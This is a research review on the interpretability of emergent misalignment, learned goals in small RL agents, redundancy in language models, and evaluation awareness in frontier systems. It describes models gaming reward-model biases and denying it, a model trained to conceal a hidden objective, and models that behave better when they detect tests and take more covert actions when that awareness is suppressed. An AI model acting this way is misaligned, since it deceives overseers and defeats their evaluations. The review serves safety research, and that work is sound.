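*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have made emergent misalignment sound more unified than it is. For each test prompt, the paper measures the distance between the original model's representation of that prompt and its average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the fine-tuning prompts, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, compared with close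 to zero for the models before fine-tuning.

That correlation is for groups of up to 20 prompts, with the best layer chosen for each model. Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so distance predicts single answers less well than it predicts group averages.

The format of the training data also affected how much misalignment emerged. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Training on the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as training on the advice versions. Format affected the directions as well. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code.

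Two directions can be at right angles and still affect the same later components, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing each one. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 percent. The two directions are evidently not interchangeable. According to Li and colleagues, the earlier finding of convergence came from datasets that all consisted of people asking for advice.

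They also object to describing the change as a general evil character. If fine-tuning switched on such a character, they reason, the model should behave like one told to be evil. But telling models to be evil did not, on average, make their answers more malicious on prompts close to the training data. The results for individual models are less clear. In Olmo, the instruction produced a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as the −0.65 from fine-tuning, whereas in Gemma 3 27B it produced +0.69.

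This evidence counts against a single on/off switch, but it is compatible with persona features. Fine-tuning could strengthen several existing characters and tie them to prompts that resemble the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and the mixture for insecure code was the most distinctive. Both sets of results fit several partial tendencies better than one complete character.

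Fast reversal of misalignment is weak evidence about the mechanism unless the experimenters have controlled for surface features such as the length of the training answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reduced misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code to 0.1 percent with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also observed rapid recovery, but traced much of it to differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

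### A hidden objective

A misaligned character usually shows in a model's answers, but it is harder to detect when the model has been trained to conceal its objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it, and to hide that objective. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, in imitation of human judgment.

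In the first of two main training stages, the model learned to predict invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. In the second, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of those biases and to deny doing so. The finished model also exploited the five held-out biases and new ones described in a prompt, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit 47 particular biases.

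Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to the model's weights and training data identified it, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The fastest discovery took one researcher 90 minutes. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which SAE features were active, and found one for reward-model biases.

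In a later analysis, Marks and colleagues examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active on this marker more than 90 percent of the time, and two of them represented reward-model biases. Information related to the model's objective was therefore present even in unrelated conversations.

These features are less informative about the mechanism. Marks and colleagues steered the model with them to test whether they caused the trained behavior. The effects were often large, but strengthening a feature sometimes made the behavior less likely instead of more likely, which the researchers could not explain. They also found that an ordinary text search with the same sentence located the invented documents without looking inside the model. The features worked better than text search on examples of the behavior itself, such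 as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, where text search usually failed.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. Using an SAE trained on the original Llama, they found one feature that was active when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or encouraged users to vote. These are separate biases described in the invented documents, and the feature was also active on the documents themselves. In the original model, it had responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including text about machine learning.

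Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a common mechanism for the different behaviors, apparently by repurposing an existing feature. Their evidence shows where the feature is active but doesn't show what happens when it is disabled, so the feature could drive the behaviors or just represent the fact that the model is exploiting a bias.

In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, training on the documents alone hardly changed how often the model exploited the biases. The rate rose only in the second stage of training, including for the five held-out biases. When the researchers skipped the documents, the second stage produced much less of this behavior. The general objective therefore depended on both the knowledge from the documents and the training to use it.

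This resembles a mechanism that needs all its parts to work, except that training did not have to build them together. The model learned about the biases by predicting the documents, before that knowledge could earn any reward. In the earlier calculation, having one part ready from the start greatly shortened the time needed to learn the other two. Pretraining on ordinary text could prepare parts of an objective in the same way, by teaching a model about reward, deception or its own training long before that knowledge affects its behavior.

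The comparison is limited because knowledge and a tendency to use it are not components. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues identified the heads or neurons that carry each one, removed them separately and together, or tested whether other components compensate. The researchers chose the objective and stated the relevant facts outright in the documents. An objective that arose by accident from scattered evidence might have many more sources, and training might have to assemble more of the objective at once.

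## Two accounts of how a network could hold a goal, tested in small agents

Alignment researchers have proposed two accounts of what a goal in a network could be. In one, the network holds a goal by searching for actions that serve it. In the other, what looks like a goal is a collection of tendencies, each of which has earned reward in particular situations. The most detailed evidence comes from two networks far smaller than a language model, one that navigates mazes and one that plays a box-pushing puzzle game.

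### A search with its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The definition depends on how the system works internally rather than on its results, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

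Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches, for outputs that meet some objective, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer. The network's objective can differ from the training objective because training scores only the network's outputs. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks red things earns as much reward as one that seeks doors, and the two behave differently only when the doors are blue.

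Such a network needs a way to predict where a plan leads, a process that generates and compares plans, and an objective to compare them by. It seems to need all three together, since an objective has no effect unless something uses it to choose. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this as a problem of "reachability", because much of a search algorithm may have to exist before it helps at all. They also expect parts with few dependencies to form first. A network might therefore become good at pursuing simple stand-ins for the training objective before it pursues the objective itself.

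They use a simple formula to show when building a search would be worthwhile:

optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization that training performs, N is the number of situations that need different behavior, and x is the optimization that the network's own search performs in each one. Building that search uses f(x) of the training optimization. Optimization is measured in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. For example, suppose P is 1,000 and building a 5-bit search takes 400. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search and 65 with it. With 200 situations, each gets 5 without it and 8 with it, so search helps when the environment is varied enough. But the formula counts only the bits needed to build the search and leaves out whether training can build it step by step. Even if a search would help overall, training could fail to find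 it if the first 300 of those 400 bits bring no improvement.

### Many influences on action

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first developed shard theory as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations.

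*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research program, applies the theory to models trained by reinforcement learning as well as to humans. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory's focus as what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

In this account, training can build values one at a time, because a tendency only needs to have led to reward in some situation. The table lists what we would expect under each account. These expectations are inferences, since neither account specifies which heads, neurons or other components are involved.

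| | Search with an objective | Many contextual influences |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one essential part | Goal-directed behavior fails in most situations | Behavior changes mainly where that influence is active |
| Altering the goal's representation | The whole behavior turns toward the new goal | Behavior shifts partly, and other influences persist |
| Order of formation | Little benefit until every part exists in some form | Influences appear separately, each after earning reward |

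These differences could be less clear in real networks. A search might have several copies of each part, so ablating one copy would have little effect. Several contextual influences might also share one planning process.

### An agent that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

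In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice with 82 percent accuracy. One of the distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An ideal route-finder would need only the step count. This result fits shard theory well, since it suggests that the cheese influences the agent more when it looks close.

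Training history mattered too. Two related networks, trained with the cheese always in the corner square or the 2-by-2 block around it, did not pursue cheese outside the top right region. Shard theory would predict this, but so would Hubinger and colleagues' account, since the reward in training barely distinguished the cheese from the corner.

The researchers looked for the network's representation of the cheese in a layer about halfway through. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose activity followed the cheese when it moved.

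They then replaced the activations of all 11 channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect this choice largely through the cheese's location. The contrast was weaker across every open square of 30 mazes, where move probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 percent when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. Many squares offer little choice, which lowers the average effect, but the channels probably carry other information as well.

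Changing a single activation in one of these channels could send the agent to a chosen part of the maze. Mini and colleagues scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the target. Averaged over all squares of medium-sized mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-move route, scores like these mean a 1.3 or 2.6 percent chance of reaching the target without a detour. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Targets far from the agent's usual route to the corner were the hardest to reach.

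The small gain from editing all 11 channels does not show that the channels can substitute for one another. The researchers used a strength of 5.5 for the single channel and 1.0 for each of the 11, so we cannot tell from the scores how the channels' effects combine. Mini and colleagues call the network's goals redundant and distributed, but they did not compare the loss from removing each channel alone with the loss from removing several together.

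They came closest to removing a goal when they subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the layer's activations. This made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at a fork. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, and the two changes did not interfere with each other when combined.

The two tendencies can be changed separately, which fits shard theory better than a single stored objective. However, subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a search-based agent would also ignore cheese it could not detect. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the subtraction changed the agent's goal or its perception of the cheese. The study examined the network only after training, so it also cannot show which tendency formed first.

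### An agent that plans its pushes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The most studied agent is a recurrent network, which reuses its stored activations. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

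Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations which way a box would next leave each square. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In many examples, the network replaced a route that turned out to be blocked, or redirected one of two boxes heading for the same target.

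The agent needed more time to plan farther ahead. In one set of levels, an obvious first push would block a corridor that the agent needed to enter later. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but had to stand still for three steps first when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the network extends its plan a few squares at a time.

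To test whether the plans control behavior, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' patterns to the network's activations to favor the long one. The agent itself took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the layer. It pushed a box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent. Adding random patterns led to the long route in at most 34 percent of trials.

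Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels in a network of the same design represent the plan directly. Of its 96 channels, 59 are path channels. One, for example, is active on squares from which a box will be pushed to the right. The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets activate path channels on nearby squares.
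2. Other weights extend each path by one square in the same direction. Weaker weights let it turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another can grow.
4. Where paths in different directions compete for a square, each suppresses the others and the strongest wins.
5. Separate channels extract the agent's next move from the completed plan.

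Two interventions support this description. When the researchers made the negative values positive, the neighboring part of the path survived in 85 percent of cases in channels for distant moves and 49 percent in channels for imminent moves. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active after the researchers deleted the weights through which the two directions suppress each other.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same network, tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and compare their values. In 2025, after finding the competition between paths, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimizers which act as agents do exist.

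The network clearly searches, but its objective is less distinct than in the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. The strength of a path's activations serves as its value, so the same activations represent both the plan and its score. That value also omits the small penalty for each move that was used in training. When the researchers started the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. It normally chooses short routes because they connect sooner. An experimenter could not give this agent a different goal by rewriting a single stored objective, because it has none.

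### How far the planner's parts depend on each other

The planner's steps form a chain. The planner needs a starting point to extend a path, and a finished path has no effect unless other channels turn it into a move. A step does not always need the steps that depend on it, since paths still form when the competition between them is disabled.

Within a step, the computation is more evenly distributed. Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what selected channels had stored and let the network recompute it from a single observation.

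| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The random set contained 37 path channels, 63 percent of the total, and caused 72 percent of the full loss. It would have caused the whole loss if every path channel were essential, and might have caused very little if most were spares. The result suggests that the function is spread across the channels, although the share of levels solved is too coarse a measure to show that their contributions are additive.

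Channels with the same label are not necessarily spares either. Twenty channels represent box movements in four directions, but some cover moves within about 10 steps and others cover moves up to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan to push two boxes across the same square at different times. Having channels in different layers also lets the network extend a path faster, because each layer can add only one square at a time.

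Replacing whole stages of the computation with averages had a more drastic effect. The researchers did this across all three layers for each of four gates, which control what the network stores and passes on. For three of the gates, the agent then solved no levels. This is more like removing every attention head in a transformer than removing one, so it shows that the stage is necessary but not how many of its parts are.

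### When planning appeared

The weights through which paths compete took shape early. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked them with this score:

score = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

"Self" is the average weight from channels for one direction to channels for the same direction, and "cross" is the average weight to channels for other directions. The score rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million steps into a 2-billion-step training run.

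The researchers call this a rapid phase transition, but the score makes it look more abrupt than it was. The score reaches +1 as soon as "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, even if they are only 0.001 and −0.001. The weights kept growing long afterward. The jump is therefore weak evidence that several parts suddenly began to work together.

Bush and colleagues examined 50 checkpoints from the first fifth of their own agent's training. The more accurately probes could decode the agent's plans, the better the agent used extra time to solve levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of extra time appeared within 70 million steps of training. None of these studies measured separately when the network began to start, extend and erase paths, so the order in which these parts formed remains unknown.

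Planning may have grown gradually once a minimal version existed. The finished network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update its plans by 1.2, it could solve levels up to 25 squares wide, so how far a plan reaches depends on the strength of these weights. Weak versions could have connected a box to a target two squares away, and the game gives a reward for each box placed. Strengthening the weights would then have increased the reward immediately. The network may have needed to acquire only a few abilities together: starting a path, extending it by a square and turning it into a move.

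The network's design also made this easier because it applies the same weights at every square and runs the same layers repeatedly. Once training has found a rule for extending a path by one square, the network can use it across the whole board.

### What carries over to language models

Both agents had to learn everything from a single task, whereas a language model has many general-purpose parts before developers train it toward any particular goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predicting people involves reasoning about how they pursue goals, and that a network might reuse this machinery to pursue its own. Training would then only need to connect an objective to an existing planner, which could avoid most of the delay caused by needing several parts at once. Shard-like tendencies could also partly exist before fine-tuning, as when fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character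 that a model learned in pretraining. Experiments on the small agents cannot test either possibility, because both agents started without such parts.

The planner's exact design is unlikely to carry over to language models. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer might learn a different algorithm. Planning does not require this exact combination of network and game, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of it in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a similar agent that played a version of Pac-Man. But in all these games, the network can mark a plan on a map of the board. A goal such as pleasing the user has no position on a grid, so researchers could not find its parts by looking for channels that track its location, as they can with a piece of cheese.

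## Model size, critical single parts and what is known about frontier models

Most experiments on compensation used language models with between 0.1 and 9 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, are generally much larger, though their developers seldom publish the sizes. The evidence doesn't support assuming that larger models have more spare components and therefore compensate more. Some models also have single weights or layers that nothing else can replace.

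### Deleting layers from deeper networks

Transformers are residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. This design alone gives some protection against damage. Suppose two layers multiply their input *x* by *f*₁ and *f*₂. The result is

(1 + *f*₂)(1 + *f*₁)*x* = *x* + *f*₁*x* + *f*₂*x* + *f*₂*f*₁*x*

The input has four routes to the output: past both layers, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. Deleting the first layer leaves two of them, *x* + *f*₂*x*. Without the additions, the only route would be *f*₂*f*₁*x*, and both layers would be essential. Each additional layer doubles the number of routes, and deleting any layer removes half of them.

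Veit and colleagues used this picture in 2016 to explain why residual networks for image recognition keep working when a layer is removed. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), these networks kept working even when no layers had been dropped during training, while networks without residual connections did not. The 2023 paper repeated the test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial.

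The number of routes doesn't measure how much each one matters. The first three terms in the formula contribute independently, but the last depends on both layers, as the induction mechanism does. Deleting either layer removes that term, so a network can do well on a general test of robustness and still lose a particular ability. Real layers are not linear, so the formula only approximates them.

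Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped neighboring layers, which did less harm than deleting a layer. The altered models usually kept 72 to 95 percent of the original's prediction accuracy, except when the change was at either end of the network, and deleting the first layer was catastrophic.

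Even 95 percent agreement on single tokens can mean large differences over a longer text. If disagreements were independent, the top predictions for 20 successive tokens would all match in about 36 percent of cases, and at 72 percent agreement in about 0.1 percent.

Models with more layers withstood these changes better, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had more backups. One layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 Small's layers but a forty-eighth of GPT-2 XL's, so the same experiment alters a smaller share of the deeper model. Lad and colleagues also note that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout and that GPT-2's layers have fewer parameters than Pythia's. Their experiments do not separate these possible causes.

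### Compensation when the task stays the same

A fairer comparison removes the same amount of useful signal from each model. When Gupta and colleagues did this for the task of choosing between two names, the three larger Pythia models compensated much less than the three smaller ones.

Depth may explain this drop as well as parameter count does. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which both have 24 layers, recovered the whole loss, while Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, which both have 32, recovered less than half. The deeper models compensated less here, although deeper models had been less affected by the deletion of a layer. Six models and one task are too few to establish a general trend, but they show that redundancy does not always rise with size when the task is held fixed.

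Larger models may instead divide the same work among more parts. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. If so, each layer does less, and removing one harms performance less even if no other part takes over its work. The larger model may also compute something new, since the maps only show which layers correspond best.

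How much damage a model can withstand also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment by Gromov and colleagues in which removing half of a model's layers had no significant effect on a broad multiple-choice test but did affect math. It would explain the difference if math relies more on chains of steps, but Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder questions made more use of the later layers.

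That result may not hold for the newest models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It must therefore do more of the work inside the network, and some of that work may involve longer chains of parts that depend on one another.

### How redundancy misleads cheap measurements

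Ablating every component of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate importance from gradients instead. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested this shortcut on four-layer transformers trained to reverse or sort short lists of numbers. Ye ranked each network's 20 components by gradient size and by how much ablating each one reduced accuracy. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversing (rank correlation 0.72) but poorly for sorting (0.27).

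In the sorting networks, the components whose importance gradients most overestimated seemed dispensable when Ye removed them one at a time, with each removal lowering accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye reports this as a 14-fold excess, which compares the joint loss with the average loss from one component rather than with the sum of the separate losses. Each network had an average of three or four overrated attention heads. If those were the components removed, their separate losses would sum to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times as large.

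The networks also varied widely. In one, removing the components separately made almost no difference on average, but removing them together reduced accuracy from 73 percent to zero. In another, removing them separately lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by only 14.

Some of the excess could come from shared work rather than backups, because Ye measured only accuracy, which does not reflect losses of margin too small to change an answer. The gradients may also be misleading, because they were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, regardless of importance.

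Ye did not test pretrained language models, so it is unclear how often this happens in them. But gradients can overrate components that share a task, and they miss a perfectly dormant backup because its gradient is zero.

### Single parts that nothing replaces

Some parts of a network have no effective substitute. Yu and colleagues reported that setting a single weight, which they called a super weight, to zero can ruin a language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B.

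In two models, zeroing the weights with the greatest magnitude had no effect, so size alone does not make a weight a super weight. A weight multiplies an incoming activation, and its contribution depends on both numbers. A weight of 2 with an input of 500 contributes 1,000, while a weight of 10 with an input of 0.1 contributes 1. Researchers therefore find super weights by looking for spikes in activity, and the pattern of spikes differs between model families.

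General tests of robustness can easily miss a single critical part. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and exactly one of them would ruin the model if deleted. Deleting 1 percent of the weights at random removes 70 million, but has only a 1 percent chance of removing the critical one. If the model tolerates the loss of the others, it will pass about 99 of 100 such tests.

A model can be robust and still have critical parts because parallel routes often depend on the same earlier components, as the name movers and their backups do. The first layer of a transformer is an extreme case because every later layer relies on its output. Lad and colleagues describe it as almost an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors.

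Other critical parts matter for narrower tasks. OLMo-2-7B needs certain retrieval heads to recall a passphrase, and one or two neurons account for much of a true-or-false judgment in the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied. Neither result means that the rest of the network contributed nothing, or that the network would be equally fragile on another task.

Sparse activity can also make a network look more redundant than it is. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes an experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. This doesn't show that the model could work without 92 percent of its neurons, because a neuron that is weakly active on one text may be strongly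 active on another.

A critical part also need not contain the ability that depends on it. Removing a computer's power supply stops a program from running, but the program isn't stored in the power supply. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* also reports that training only the super weights or their neighborhoods failed. A weight can therefore be essential to a model's behavior even if training it is not a useful way to change that behavior.

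Finding a critical part also doesn't show that training had to build several parts together. The model may have started to depend on that part only later, as Pythia-1B did with head 13.7 for subject-verb agreement.

### How far circuit tracing reaches

Outside researchers usually cannot run ablations on frontier models because they lack access to the weights. Most of the public evidence comes from the developers' research papers and from system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and risks.

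The most detailed account of circuits in a commercial model is the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. They also traced how the model adds two numbers. Their method produces an attribution graph, a map of the features that contributed to a particular answer. They wrote that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the model they understood, because the prompts were not a random sample of its uses and even a good graph covers only one prompt.

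Attribution graphs would also miss a backup that contributes only after damage, because they describe a run of the intact model. Researchers can check a graph by disabling some of its features, but they would have to disable more parts of the model to find all the substitutes.

In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic later used attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate particular behaviors. This requires much less than a full account of the model, because a graph can reveal one cause of an unwanted action even if it leaves out others.

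### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Several system cards from 2025 and 2026 examine evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested.

The Transformer news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for suspicious content and AI safety grew stronger during training. These features were also active when Sonnet 4.5 read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, researchers steered the model along such features and along directions computed from pairs of statements that called a scenario real or fictional. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and, in some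 cases, misbehaved more often.

This is causal evidence that the representations affect goal-relevant behavior, but it does not show how many components produce them. A small rise in misbehavior could mean that the representations have little influence on the model's choices, that steering removed only part of the signal, or that other components restored some of it. Measuring the response at several steering strengths, and then freezing the later components that respond, would help distinguish these cases.

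Anthropic also inhibited representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.5. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected its behavior only modestly. A model can therefore represent a fact clearly without that fact greatly affecting its behavior.

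Anthropic measured how often internal evidence of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 was connected to a concrete choice. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more indicated such a connection. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

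That 43 percent is a share of transcripts and doesn't measure how much awareness changed the model's behavior, since in some of them the model might have made the same choice without recognizing the test. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect.

A study of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini estimated how much awareness of being tested reduces covert actions, but it changed the models' written reasoning instead of their internal activity. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* reports that removing this awareness from the reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, while adding it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Awareness therefore reduced covert actions by about 45 percent in the first experiment and 24 percent in the second.

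A newer method can detect awareness that a model never puts into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a residual stream vector in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. But they do not show how many components wrote this information to the residual stream.

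### The move away from complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models' mechanisms completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this had proven difficult and that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers, have increased the need to find out why a model misbehaved. Models' written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to why they behave as they do, as they do more of their thinking internally.

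Translating internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't show how a behavior's parts combine. For example, it needs to detect the signal for deception, but not every component that contributes to it.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, who had worked on self-repair and copy suppression, were among those who signed it.

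Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. On this view, which Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, researchers were too quick to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If Cammarata is right, researchers would need to re-examine the idea that overlapping features explain emergent misalignment. But even if they knew what each neuron responds to, they would still need to find out which neurons can replace one another and which work only together.

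### Tests that developers have not published

No developer appears to have published results from any of the following tests on a frontier model. The last column gives the largest language model in the main studies that used each test.

| Test | What it measures | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing lost direct effect with total effect | How much of the loss the network restores | Pythia-12B |
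| Removing the main components and then their possible backups | Whether other components become more important | 8 billion parameters |
| Varying how much of a signal is removed | Whether compensation is gradual or sudden | 9 billion parameters |
| Removing and restoring the same components | Whether they depend on or replace one another | GPT-2 Medium, 355 million parameters |
| Supplying some parts ready-made during training | Which parts delay the rest | Two-layer transformer |
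| Measuring self-repair throughout training | When compensation appears | None |

The system-card experiments come closest to the third test because steering can vary the strength of a signal. However, they mainly measure the model's answers, and the test also requires measuring how each later component responds. Layer-skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B did not measure self-repair, but they show that some internal measurements are practical in much larger models.

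Cammarata's work suggests that size alone does not prevent researchers from studying individual neurons in models with trillions of parameters. Access is the greater obstacle for closed models, because outside researchers cannot remove components through an ordinary chat interface. Anthropic already has features for evaluation awareness and scenarios where suppressing them changes behavior. It could repeat those experiments while freezing the later components that respond to the suppression, which would show whether those components had been restoring part of the suppressed behavior.
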